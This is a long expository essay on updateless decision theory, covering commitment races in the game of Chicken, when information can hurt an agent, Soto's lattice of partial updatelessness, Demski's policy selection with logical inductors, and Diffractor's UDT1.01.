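A small correction to Alice's prior would have prevented the crash. Let *s* be the proportion of drivers who reason as she does and adopt the same policy. If she always dares, she will crash into these drivers as well as the 5 per cent who are stubborn for other reasons, so always daring is worth −10 × (0.05 + *s*). The yielding policy never gives her less than −1, so once *s* reaches 5 per cent, always daring is no longer better, even by her own prior. But she has to include these drivers in her prior before she freezes it.

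Knowing about the danger does not remove the temptation to commit early. Suppose Alice thinks Ben has seen the same problem and decided to yield to be safe. If his decision does not depend on hers, she can dare without risk, so she again has a reason to commit to daring before he changes his mind. Drivers who go updateless late also make early commitment more attractive. If they have already learned which drivers always dare, they will commit to yielding to those drivers, who will then get 0 against each of them. With these payoffs, committing early to dare beats yielding as long as fewer than one in ten of the drivers one meets have made the same commitment.

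### Can information about commitments still do harm?

One participant in the LessWrong discussions replied that commitment races arise only when information about other agents' commitments has negative value for everyone. Each agent hurries to commit before it learns something that would deter it from committing. Nothing an updateless agent learns can deter it from following its policy, so on this view updateless agents should never enter a commitment race.

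The reply is correct about an agent that is already updateless. After her rewrite, Alice can read anything about Ben without weakening her position. Before the rewrite, though, she is updateful, and learning of his commitment can weaken her position, so she has to hurry to become updateless. An agent that was updateless from the start would avoid this problem, but someone would still have had to choose its prior, possibly while competing with others who were choosing priors for their own agents.

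The reply also assumes that the prior is good. An updateless agent uses its prior to judge that information has no negative value. Under Alice's frozen prior, reading Ben's code neither harms nor helps her, since she will dare in any case. Someone who knew both drivers would see that the information could gain her 9 points, the difference between crashing and yielding, if she acted on it. Instead she dares and crashes, even though she knows what Ben will do. To keep her safe, her prior would have needed to give roughly the right weight to the different ways other drivers arrive at their policies, including the possibility that they froze theirs without looking at hers.

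With a better prior, Alice could commit early and still learn. Suppose her 5 per cent estimate comes from two possibilities. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that no drivers are stubborn, and a 10 per cent chance that half of them are. Suppose also that some research, which her own policy cannot influence, would tell her which is true. She could adopt the policy of doing the research first, then always daring if there are no stubborn drivers and yielding to those who dare if half are stubborn. It is worth

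0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1

This is better than the −0.5 she expects from always daring, and she can adopt the policy on the first day, before doing any research. Demski makes the general point that deciding earlier is always better if one option is to decide later.

But Alice will see the value of waiting only if her prior includes both possibilities. If she just has a figure of 5 per cent and no idea that research could change it, she will expect to gain nothing by learning more, and she will settle on always daring.

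A very young agent is likely to be in this position. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski asked whether there is a principled way to avoid the chaos of very early beliefs without the agent learning things it should ignore. In the later post, he says that early beliefs would at least have to reflect how poor they are, so that the agent does not choose its policy too quickly. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* mentions a similar hope, for a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart. Ideally, Demski says, early beliefs would reflect all the possibilities that later thinking might raise, so that a policy chosen at the start would respond to them properly. He reported in 2019 that nobody had found such a prior.

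## Can an agent choose which facts its actions depend on?

In the research example, Alice's best policy always responded to her findings but sometimes ignored the other driver's move. An agent that always knew which facts to respond to could keep the benefits of learning without letting others coerce it. Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, published in February 2024, that no rule for picking those facts works for every set of beliefs an agent might have.

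### What an agent gains and loses by responding to a fact

When an agent's action depends on a fact, the agent can adapt to that fact, but whoever controls the fact then has some control over the action. This is why Alice loses to a responsive predictor when she does the opposite of what he does. She gives up what Soto calls "strategicness", her ability to influence what others do through her policy. She can keep it by ignoring his move, but then she crashes into the stubborn drivers.

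An agent faces this trade-off separately for every fact it might learn. Soto's example is whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd. The agent might face a counterfactual mugging that uses this digit instead of a coin, and it would then do better, judged from its prior, if its choice did not depend on the answer. A quiz host might also ask for the digit, and then knowing it would help. If the agent were sure that the digit was useful only in the quiz, it could commit to working out the answer there and forgetting it afterwards. If it were sure that the mugging was the only danger, it could commit to paying in the mugging and use the digit everywhere else. But agents usually can't list the situations in which a fact will matter, or even the facts they might come across.

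Responding to others is the more cautious course, and Soto compares the choice to gambling. Gamblers who always maximise their expected wealth tend to go broke sooner than those who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule that limits each stake to a share of the gambler's money. Similarly, agents that adapt might outlast those committed to daring. But the agents that adapt might also lose most of their resources to opponents who exploit them, and Soto does not claim to know which effect is larger.

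### Why free information usually helps

When nobody else is responding to the agent, there is no such trade-off. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Let *k* stand for something the agent might learn, P(*k*) for its prior probability, and V(*a*, *k*) for the value of act *a* when *k* is true. An agent that acts at once must pick one act for every case. An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each case, so

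maxₐ Σₖ P(k) · V(a, k) ≤ Σₖ P(k) · maxₐ V(a, k)

The right-hand side cannot be smaller, because the agent that looks can still choose the same act in every case.

Suppose Alice meets a driver who pays no attention to her and dares with probability 5 per cent. If she dares without looking, she expects −0.5. If she looks first and does the opposite of what he does, she expects 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05. Swerving without looking is also worse than looking, because whenever he swerves she would do better by daring.

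Both sides of the inequality use the same probabilities P(*k*). This is correct for the inattentive driver, but not when others respond to the agent's policy. Of the drivers Alice expected to meet in the earlier example, only the stubborn 5 per cent dare if she always dares, but all of them dare if she looks and adapts. Looking therefore leaves her worse off, even though her information is no less accurate, because the other drivers respond to how she uses it.

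*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a case in which an agent gets less money if it looks at useless information. Before choosing between a black box and a white one, the agent can look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a predictor expected it to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she expected it not to look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. If she is always right, an agent that looks and then reasons correctly about the boxes gets $1, while an agent that doesn't look gets $2.

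Good's argument has other assumptions that can fail even without a predictor. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* notes that knowing a fact can change the value of an act, as when a plot summary spoils a crime novel. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that the agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalization, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence. If it has doubts, rationality can require it to turn down free, relevant information.

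Game theorists have long known that information can hurt a player. In games such as Chicken, where a crash is bad for both drivers, more information can hurt some or all players. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, information cannot hurt the player who receives it, according to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020). She can ignore it and still guarantee the result she could guarantee before. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) adds that the harm can occur even when the game has only one equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, both before and after the information changes. So the harm does not always come from players settling on the worse of several possible outcomes.

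When learning a fact hurts a player, it is often because her opponent knows she has learned it. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* describes a game in which player 2 expects a payoff of 2 if she knows nothing about the state of the world. If she learns the state and player 1 knows that she has, player 1 changes strategy, and she expects only 1. If she learns it while player 1 wrongly believes she hasn't, she expects 3.

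Alice would gain from secrecy in the same way. Suppose the responsive drivers swerve because they wrongly believe that she always dares. If she secretly watches for the stubborn drivers and gives way to them, her expected payoff is −0.05 instead of −0.5, as long as nobody finds out.

Liu also found a case where secrecy may not help. Some players assign an event a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and judge each option by the worst case in that range. New evidence can widen the range, so such a player may prefer to know less even if her opponent never learns what she knows.

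A player can also do better with a little information than with a lot. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) analyses games in which a player can pay for a chance to see the opponent's move. In one of these games, a small chance of seeing the move helps her. But once information is cheap enough that she sees the move more often than a certain threshold, the opponent switches to a safer strategy and her payoff falls.

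### Learning everything and using only what helps

An agent could try to learn whatever it can and then act only on the facts that help. The participant who argued that updateless agents should never enter a commitment race also proposed this, and suggested ways to build it into software. One was to flag a fact as something to ignore in a given situation. Another was to do some of the thinking in a sandbox, a separate program that returns only true and useful conclusions.

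Soto replies that the same problem arises for the procedure the agent uses to decide which facts to use. If that procedure depends on everything the agent has learned, others can influence the agent through it. If it doesn't, the agent has settled in advance what it will ignore, as an updateless agent does.

Suppose Alice sees the other driver dare and asks whether to act on this fact. Acting on it gives her −1 and ignoring it gives her −10, so she acts on it and swerves. A responsive driver foresees this and dares. She could add a second procedure for deciding when to overrule the first. But if the second procedure takes his move into account, she will still swerve, and if it doesn't, it is a fixed policy based on what she believed when she adopted it. The same would be true of a third procedure.

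A sandbox doesn't avoid this. If the program inside reads the driver's code and then decides what to tell Alice, her action still depends on his code, although she has never seen it. Soto notes that if the program is a copy of the agent's reasoning, the copy could do the damage just by noticing a harmful fact, even if it chose not to pass the fact on.

In a separate discussion of Soto's views, a commenter suggested that an agent can learn about the other side and keep its advantage if it first chooses a policy without using what it knows about them, then immediately applies the policy to that knowledge. The choice of policy then stays simple enough for others to predict. Alice could use this method to learn that the other driver has dared without giving in to him. But she would still have to choose her policy using only the beliefs she allowed herself in the first step, so this is the second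 of Soto's two options. She can fix her policy without staying ignorant, though it remains open whether those beliefs were good enough to base it on.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Soto

Soto's essay describes updateless agents as scared to learn anything more. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that updatelessness is not a refusal to learn. For an updateless agent, learning means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted it to react in that situation. The reaction may not be the best one for the agent's actual situation, but the agent never accepted that as the standard of rational choice. It therefore does not need to stay ignorant to remain consistent.

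Yudkowsky allowed one exception, where someone perversely punishes an agent just for learning, but he thought even then the punisher must lose something by it.

Soto agreed with the main point and admitted to perhaps caricaturing updateless agents for illustration. An updateless agent can decide in advance to let a future action depend on future information. If it has to press a red button under a red light and a blue button under a blue light, it will look at the light, just as an updateful agent would. Soto had used "scared" to mean that the agent, based on its prior, judged it better for almost all of its actions not to depend on what it might learn.

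But Soto thought this did not solve the problem. The agent must still decide whether and exactly how its action should depend on a given fact. Dependence helps it respond well in some situations but lets others take advantage of it in some. There is no rule for predicting which will happen that works whatever the agent believes, and the agent has to decide before it lets its thinking depend on the other side.

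A change to the research example, where using the findings was worth −0.1 and always daring −0.5, shows how far the answer depends on beliefs. Suppose Alice now suspects that drivers may be able to plant false findings, and that if they can, they will always make it look as if half of them are stubborn. She will then give way to everyone who dares, so they will all dare and she will get −1. If *t* is the probability that they can do this, using the research is worth

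(1 − t) × (−0.1) + t × (−1) = −0.1 − 0.9t

This is better than −0.5 only if *t* is below 4/9. Alice could look for signs of tampering, but then she would have to ask whether drivers can fake those too, so at some point she has to rely on what she believed before she looked.

Soto added that updateless agents with different priors may choose policies that clash, as agents with different ideas of fairness do. Yudkowsky expects very capable agents to find ways to avoid such clashes. Soto had seen no convincing argument that they will, and doubted that greater ability alone would be enough. A program that gets better at Go becomes more likely to beat a human, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, as agents get better at cooperating, they may also get better at finding tricks that win them a slightly larger share.

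Soto granted that updateless choice is exactly right for anyone who wants only the highest expected value under a given prior, and found that view appealing. The argument against it is that such agents will probably do worse on average in a complicated world, because a bad prior can trap them and they will more often fail to coordinate.

The participant who had suggested sandboxes then defended Yudkowsky's position. They argued that if an agent wants to avoid learning a true fact, it has found a situation its future self would handle badly, and it can fix this by binding its future self. At worst, it could always do what it would have done without knowing the fact. Soto replied that an agent can also be wrong about which facts to ignore, and that acting as it would have in ignorance may be a very poor choice.

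The two came closer to agreeing when they separated solving the problem for one prior from solving it for every prior. Soto thinks solving it for one prior may be possible, and that most strategic thinking may be safe for agents with sensible beliefs. After this exchange, Yudkowsky's claim holds only as a claim about what an updateless agent can expect according to its own prior.

### Eight commitments about three facts

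An agent can also be partially updateless, ignoring some kinds of information and responding to others. Two days after the essay, Soto published *The lattice of partial updatelessness*, which gives a formal structure to the options between responding to everything and responding to nothing. In this post, an agent "updates on" a fact if some of its actions would have been different had the fact been different. A commitment is a set of facts on which the agent will not update.

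Suppose there are only three facts that Alice could learn: the other driver's move, the result of her research, and the weather. She can put each of them in the set or leave it out, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 commitments:

- One ignores nothing. This is complete updatefulness.
- Three ignore a single fact.
- Three ignore two facts.
- One ignores all three. This is complete updatelessness.

One commitment is more updateful than another if the facts it ignores are only some of those the other ignores. Ignoring the move is more updateful than ignoring the move and the weather. But ignoring the move is neither more nor less updateful than ignoring the research, since under each commitment Alice responds to something she disregards under the other. For the same reason, ignoring the move cannot be ranked against ignoring both the research and the weather, even though the latter commitment ignores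 more facts. The eight commitments form 28 pairs, 9 of which cannot be ranked. Mathematicians call this kind of partial ordering a lattice.

The order also doesn't say which commitment is better. Suppose the weather makes no difference to Alice's payoffs, and nobody can tamper with her research. She responds to any fact she has not committed to ignore in whatever way looks best once she knows it. With her beliefs from the research example, her options are worth the following:

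| What Alice ignores | What she does | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives way to anyone who dares | −1 |
| His move | Dares if no drivers are stubborn, swerves if half are | −0.1 |
| The research | Gives way to anyone who dares | −1 |
| Both | Always dares | −0.5 |

Committing to ignore his move raises the value from −1 to −0.1, and committing to ignore the research as well lowers it to −0.5. If drivers could plant findings, ignoring both could have the highest value.

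One reader asked Soto whether total updatelessness would mean always taking the same action. Read literally, the definition implies that no future fact could change what the agent does. But future facts usually can change what an agent that follows updateless decision theory does, because its best policy may respond to many things, such as the red and blue lights.

### Commitments that a finite program can describe

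A real agent could learn any of infinitely many facts. If the facts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, there are uncountably many sets of them, so no numbered list could include every set. An agent can adopt a commitment only by running a program that carries it out. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the programs can be put in a numbered list. Most sets of facts therefore have no program that picks them out.

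An agent can always commit to ignoring a finite list of facts, or to responding only to a finite list. If a set is infinite and also leaves out infinitely many facts, the agent needs a rule for telling which facts are in it, and only some of these sets have such a rule. The rule could be as simple as rejecting any message that contains the word "dare", or as elaborate as running a copy of the agent's own reasoning on each new fact. An elaborate rule can make finer distinctions, but it takes more computation and its results are harder to foresee.

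The agent doesn't know all the facts or all the programs. Soto gives it a smaller set of facts it has thought of but whose truth it doesn't know, and a smaller set of programs it has thought of. For each of these programs, the agent knows that certain facts would get through and certain others would be blocked, but it doesn't yet know what the program would do with the rest.

An agent can still commit to such a program, and Soto thinks people do something similar all the time when they adopt a way of making decisions because its structure seems sound. But the commitment is riskier the less the agent knows about what the program would do.

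At each step, the agent can either think a little more about some program or stop and commit to one. But learning that a program would let a certain piece of information through is already a way of updating, so the agent cannot examine all its options without updating before it decides how much to learn. It has to decide when to stop thinking based on what it has worked out so far.

Soto also describes two ways in which real facts fail to fit the model. One is that facts overlap, so an agent may learn one from others. Suppose Alice commits to ignoring the other driver's move but stays free to respond to anything she sees on the road. If she sees his steering wheel lying there, she will know he is going to dare, and her commitment won't stop her from responding to that. One could try to describe the world using only facts that reveal nothing about one another, but Soto isn't sure this is possible,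 and expects such facts to look strange and complicated if it is.

The other difficulty is that an agent is often partly aware of facts it can't state. It may suspect that a line of thought would reveal something important and surprising, or would probably make it more willing to yield. A model that only separates the facts an agent has considered from those it hasn't does not represent such hunches. Soto sketches a way to add them, by letting the agent hold rough opinions about whole groups of facts, but the model becomes unwieldy as it expands to cover everything a reasoning agent might do.

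### Random and provisional commitments

A commenter on the lattice post noted that an agent can also commit to ignoring a fact with some probability between 0 and 1. Soto agreed that the formalism could include this and expected it to be interesting. This option makes a large difference in Chicken. Suppose the other driver has the same payoffs as Alice and can foresee her probabilities but not the result of a random draw. If he swerves, she dares. If he dares, she ignores that and dares too with probability 0.11, and otherwise swerves.

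A responsive driver now expects 0.11 × (−10) = −1.1 from daring and −1 from swerving, so he swerves and Alice gets 0. Against a stubborn driver, she expects

0.11 × (−10) + 0.89 × (−1) = −1.99

If 5 per cent of drivers are stubborn, the policy has an expected payoff of about −0.1, compared with −0.5 for always daring and −1 for always giving way to a driver who dares. It does better than giving way as long as no more than half of the drivers are stubborn. Alice keeps most of the advantage of ignoring the other driver's move, with a much lower risk of a crash.

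She does need to know how much the other driver fears a crash. If he would lose only 2 in a crash, she would have to ignore his move more than half the time to make him swerve. He must also be unable to predict the draw, or he could dare whenever she was going to yield. A commenter on Soto's earlier essay noted that quantum sources of randomness can guarantee that the draw is unpredictable, even to an opponent with vastly more computing power.

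The commenter on the lattice post also described more complicated conditions, such as updating only on learning that at least three of five facts are true. The model can handle this condition by treating "at least three of the five are true" as a further fact. Provisional commitments are harder to fit in. An agent might generally ignore a fact but, in some circumstances, run a long calculation to decide whether to release itself from that commitment. Others may then need too much computation to work out whether it is really committed, and an agent that wants to be hard to predict might make the calculation longer on purpose. This would not help Alice much in Chicken, because a driver who suspects that she will release herself has a reason to dare.

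### What the formalism leaves open

The lattice shows that agents cannot all be ranked on a single scale from updateful to updateless, because two agents may each ignore something that the other responds to. It also shows that an agent can reject complete updatelessness and still keep some of its advantages. But the agent is still free to choose which facts to ignore, and the formalism doesn't assign values to the options. Alice based the values in her table on her beliefs about stubborn drivers.

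Some proposals would narrow the choice by treating some kinds of information differently from others. One reader of Soto's essay wanted agents to respond to everything they work out by thinking and to be updateless only about what they observe. Open-minded updatelessness, proposed by Macé and colleagues, lets an agent revise its plans when it thinks of a possibility that its prior left out. Soto regards this as a family of partial commitments, because the agent still has to decide what counts as a new possibility, and a broader definition makes the agent more updateful.

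Requiring consistency does not settle the matter either, because an agent can be perfectly stable, in the sense of keeping its own properties over time, and still have started from a foolish prior. In Soto's view, an agent would never gain from making a further commitment only if it chose everything from a single prior and never revised it. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies more precisely when agents that maximise expected utility, including several kinds of updateless agent, would be stable in this sense.

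Soto concluded that developing the formalism further would not help much in deciding what to ignore, and that it would be more useful to look at particular facts and programs, and at rough signs that a line of thought is safe to pursue. For example, if an agent noticed that discoveries in some area had rarely weakened anyone's bargaining position, it would have a reason to keep learning about that area. But it would already have to know something about the area to notice this.

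## Should an agent also disregard what it works out by thinking?

If Alice knows another driver's payoffs and how he makes decisions, she can work out, without watching him, that he will dare. A commitment to ignore what she sees other drivers do wouldn't cover this conclusion, because she reached it by reasoning.

Her uncertainty about his move was partly *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle. *Logical Induction* (2018), a talk at Cambridge, gives as an example the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Nobody has proved or disproved it, but related theorems provide some evidence for it, such as Yitang Zhang's theorem that infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes lie less than 70 million apart. The answer follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so finding it takes more thought but no new data.

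Much of decision theory leaves out this kind of uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a video-game player named Alexei who can hold an entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every sequence of button presses would do in each game he might be playing. Real agents have to work such things out, so they can wonder whether to act on the results.

### The mugging without a coin

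Suppose the stranger in counterfactual mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, so that he asks for the $100 when the digit is odd and rewards likely payers when it is even. An agent that doesn't know the digit gives each case a probability of one half, so paying is again worth $450 on average. Suppose the agent then calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. An updateful agent refuses to pay, while an agent that is updateless about logic as well as observations keeps using one half and pays.

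Paying seems stranger here than it did with the coin, because the coin could have landed tails but the digit could never have been even. The agent gives up $100 for the sake of a mathematically impossible case.

It is also unclear what the stranger is predicting. When the digit is really even, he has to predict what the agent would do after finding that it was odd. No correct calculation gives that result, so he has to imagine the agent miscalculating. If the agent checks its answer by several methods, he has to decide which ones to alter. Two agents that always behave identically could get different rewards because his imagined changes would fool one of them and not the other.

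In another version of the puzzle, the stranger never has to imagine different arithmetic. Before either he or the agent can compute the digit, he estimates how likely the agent is to pay if it turns out to be odd. Later, they both compute it. If it is odd, he asks for the $100, and if it is even, he pays $1,000 with a probability equal to his estimate. At the time of the estimate, an agent that he is sure will pay expects to gain $450.

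### Thinking about a rival is a rough simulation of him

Soto doesn't expect anyone to meet this stranger. But in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he says bargaining could produce situations with the same structure. If another driver decides by following a procedure, his move is the output of a calculation, much like a digit of pi.

Suppose an updateful Alice at first thinks Ben will almost certainly swerve. Then she considers his incentives. He would hate a crash, but he knows that she would too, and he has probably asked himself what she will do if she expects him to dare. At each step she is copying a piece of Ben's reasoning, so she is running a crude simulation of him, and there is no clear point at which thinking about his incentives becomes learning his move.

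Even an inaccurate simulation can change what she does. With her payoffs, she will swerve once she thinks Ben is more than 10 per cent likely to dare. If Ben can foresee what she will conclude, he will dare, and she would have done better if she had been unable to think about him. She therefore has a reason to commit before thinking about him.

Being updateless about conclusions reached by thinking would remove the reason to commit hastily, but it is harder than being updateless about observations. Scott Garrabrant explains why in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the toy models where updatelessness is clearly defined, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only by observing. It is as capable at the beginning as it will ever be, so it can choose a policy for its later selves to follow blindly.

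A real agent's later selves will also have worked out more mathematics. The early agent can't write out a response to every conclusion they might reach, so it has to choose a complicated program and hand over control without fully understanding what the program will do. Garrabrant compares this to other problems in which a limited agent directs a more powerful one, usually a human directing an AI. Whatever guides the agent has to be simple enough for its early self to follow, and the later self has to keep serving that guide after becoming far more capable.

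### Early beliefs choose the policy

Demski proposed a workaround in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent thinks briefly and chooses a policy, then thinks for much longer and follows the policy. It gets its beliefs from a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs.

A logical inductor works like a betting market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if a theorem prover eventually proves the statement and nothing if it disproves it, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Each trader is a program with limited computing time that bets on some pattern. The algorithm sets prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader could make unlimited profits this way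 by betting on it, so the prices come to reflect all such patterns.

If no fast program can predict the late digits of pi, a logical inductor's price for "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents and its price for "this digit is odd" settles near 50 cents. The inductor also learns to treat its later prices as more accurate than its current ones.

Policy selection uses the market at two different times. Let Pₙ be the prices after *n* steps of computation, and let *f(n)* be a much smaller number of steps. A policy π is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ and returns an action. The agent picks the π that maximises

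E₍early₎[U | the agent runs π]

where the expectation uses the prices after only *f(n)* steps. Then it lets the market run on to step *n* and does what π prescribes for the prices it finds there. The early prices are its prior, and the later prices are its observation.

Suppose the agent might face either the mugging or a quiz host who asks about the same digit. After *f(n)* steps, a share in "odd" still costs 50 cents, so the agent adopts a policy of paying in the mugging and, in the quiz, giving whichever answer has the higher price later. This quiz policy beats any answer it could fix now, because the early prices already imply that the later prices will be more accurate.

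The agent never has to list the digit as a fact to ignore. When Stuart Armstrong suggested committing to ignore the result of the logical coin, Demski replied that not every fact fits neatly under "ignore" or "use". He preferred to ask how the agent wants its action to respond to the information.

### A predictor the agent can simulate

The method also handles a puzzle called agent simulates predictor. The puzzle uses the two boxes from the case that Schwarz disputed, but the agent can't see into the box that may hold $1 million. The predictor also has less computing power than the agent, and can run the market for more than *f(n)* steps but far fewer than *n*.

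An agent that acts on all its thinking will simulate the predictor and learn whether the box is full. Either way, it can get another $1,000 by taking both boxes, so it takes both. The predictor can't follow the agent's whole calculation, but it can learn from a long series of similar cases that such agents take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent gets $1,000, though it might have got the million if it had less computing power.

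An agent that uses policy selection chooses its policy at an early stage, before it knows what the predictor will do. This stage is short enough for the predictor to run, so the predictor can respond to the policy the agent chooses. In the agent's early probability estimates, a policy of taking one box is associated with that box being full, so the agent chooses that policy. It still takes only that box after it later computes that the box is full.

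The best policy depends on the predictor's rule. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95 per cent likely to take one box, the agent can take both boxes slightly less than 5 per cent of the time and gain almost $50 on average. If the predictor instead puts in $1 million multiplied by that probability, each percentage point the agent adds to its chance of taking both boxes costs it $10,000 and gains it $10, so the agent should always take one box.

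Alice could use the same method against a responsive driver who thinks less than she does. She would choose her policy before working out his move, and he would need enough time to follow her choice. But if he also used policy selection, with an early stage of his own, the two drivers could again compete to choose first. Demski expected the results to change dramatically when such agents have early stages of different lengths, but he did not settle the game theory.

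### How long should the early stage be?

If the early stage is too long, the market computes the digit before the agent chooses its policy, and the agent refuses to pay in the mugging. If it is too short, the prices are almost arbitrary, and the agent commits itself to a foolish policy. An agent can shorten the early stage so that it pays even when the digit is fairly easy to compute, but then it must "accept crazier possibilities" when it chooses, as Demski puts it. He calls policy selection a dirty trick because it doesn't help with choosing *f*.

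In some problems, an agent has to choose without knowing very basic facts. Suppose a creator wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs its program only after checking that the agent will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. To see a reason to plant, it has to choose its policy before it knows that it exists. If its early beliefs include axioms about itself or any sense data, it may already be able to infer that it exists.

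More thinking before the choice can also help, as a smaller version of the mugging shows. Suppose the stranger's reward is only $200, so that always paying is worth ½ × $200 − ½ × $100 = $50. A short calculation gives the agent a hint about whether the digit is odd or even, and the hint is right three times out of four. The policy of paying then has these values:

Hint says even: 0.75 × $200 − 0.25 × $100 = $125

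Hint says odd: 0.25 × $200 − 0.75 × $100 = −$25

An agent that gets the hint first can choose to pay only when the hint is "even", which is worth ½ × $125 = $62.50 on average.

This assumes that when the stranger asks what the agent would do if the digit were odd, he leaves the hint as it really was. Suppose instead he imagines the hint would have said odd too. Then an agent that refuses on that hint never gets the reward, but it still pays $100 whenever the digit is odd and the hint wrongly says even. Getting the hint first is now worth −$12.50, and the agent should have chosen to pay before doing the calculation. How much it should think first depends on how the stranger makes his predictions, which it may only be able to find out by thinking about him.

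In a comment on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. Soto replied that he and Demski had tried adding levels. The extra levels gave more protection from harmful conclusions but left more decisions to very poor early beliefs. He thinks no general method can find the right stopping point, because only long thought or a lucky prior could tell the agent which information to use. Armstrong had asked whether an agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide at once what to do about them, but Demski thought its beliefs at that point would be too poor to recognise them.

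Policy selection may fail on another puzzle, Troll Bridge, whatever *f* is. The agent sometimes explores, meaning it takes an action just to learn what happens. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses to explore, and otherwise lets the agent cross safely. Using Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, the agent seems able to prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It then crosses only to explore, so the bridge blows up every time it does, which appears to confirm the proof. A shorter early stage delays this, but as long as *f(n)* keeps growing, the agent eventually finds the proof within that stage. Demski said he had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted that it worked.

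### Updating on computations only

One reader of Soto's essay proposed that an agent be updateless about its observations but use everything it works out by thinking. Such an agent would not need to choose *f*. It would still pay when the mugging uses a coin, but would refuse when it uses a digit of pi. The reader thought cases like the second would be rare, and that an agent could deal with them by other means, such as building another agent to act for it.

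The reader's main argument was that an agent that acts on its later thinking never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, so commitment races should end reasonably. Such an agent might avoid the earlier crash between Alice and Ben. Alice might work out that a driver in Ben's position would reason as she did and always dare. She could then recalculate her policy and yield to drivers who dare, even though she still wouldn't update on seeing Ben dare.

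Soto doubted there is a sharp line between what an agent observes and what it computes. He cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that no clear boundary separates truths that hold by meaning alone from truths about the world. Suppose Alice reads Ben's code and works out that it will dare. Reading the code is an observation and working out what it does is a computation, but her conclusion depends on both.

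The reader disagreed, arguing that once we specify the agent's prior over possible universes and the channel through which it observes its own universe, everything it calculates internally counts as computation. On this definition, Alice may work out what each program Ben might be running would do, but she must not give one of them extra weight because she has read it. Another commenter added that even unlimited computing power, which would remove all logical uncertainty, would leave an agent uncertain about which world it is in.

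Soto was willing to assume that all advanced agents would draw the line in the same place. He was more worried that some of them would exploit others' willingness to act on their thinking. If a driver commits early to daring and Alice works this out, she will give way. Soto would follow the proposal if he were very sure that nobody else would take advantage of it. But he did not think it very likely that all advanced agents would settle on it, because they might start with different priors and make commitments before their beliefs converged.

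The reader asked why it would matter if a few agents were updateless about logic, and wanted a realistic bargaining case where this would help. The reader thought Soto's own bargaining example showed such agents making terrible decisions. Soto objected that an agent would have to choose any commitment device before it had thought much, so it might choose a bad one. The reader had not meant the device as a full solution, and was willing to lose some value to avoid the complications of being updateless about logic.

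The weak predictor is a problem for the claim that clear thinking never leaves an agent worse off. An agent that acts on all its computations gets $1,000 from that predictor, but would get $1 million if it were known to be unable to simulate the predictor. If the agent foresees this before it starts thinking, it has a reason to commit to a policy first. The proposal does guarantee that an agent will never carry out a policy it knows to be based on a miscalculation. That may justify the loss if few opponents base their behaviour on what the agent will conclude.

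### Making updateless choice computable

In the forum series *UDT1.01*, Diffractor (2024) tried to turn updateless choice into an algorithm that might one day run on a computer. UDT 1.1 compares every possible policy, and there are usually far too many to compare. With two possible observations, two possible actions and five time steps, an agent may have to act in 31 situations, so it has 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, policies. With ten steps, there are 1,023 situations and more than 10³⁰⁷ policies.

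Faster search is not enough, because for any policy there could be a world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every departure from it. No agent can learn to do well in all such worlds. A defender of UDT could reply that an agent with a good prior will know which of these worlds are likely, but *UDT1.01* objects that this puts an enormous amount of information into the prior without explaining where that information comes from.

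Diffractor therefore considers only worlds with a simpler structure. In these worlds, changing what the agent does in one situation shifts the probability of each later observation by an amount that doesn't depend on its actions elsewhere. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* estimates that describing such a world in the ten-step example takes about two million numbers, and that an agent needs only about two thousand if it tracks just how its actions affect its expected utility.

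The simpler structure also lets us ask whether an agent will outgrow its foolish early commitments. Diffractor compares how probable a situation is with how much the agent's action there can influence other situations, for instance through a predictor. The agent will mostly do what is best in its current situation if the probability is greater, and mostly follow its early plan if the influence is greater. An agent that believes in a world that punishes every departure from one policy will see great influence everywhere and may never deviate. In a strict version of Diffractor's simpler worlds, the total influence is limited, and an agent should expect to defer to its first self at most about once, though it might still defer often in situations it originally thought very improbable.

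Diffractor also examined whether an agent should think longer before it decides. An argument like Good's suggests it should, since an agent that waits can choose whichever action looks best after more thought. A logical inductor's current estimate of an action's value eventually matches the estimate it expects to have later, so it expects the later choice to be at least as good as the best choice now.

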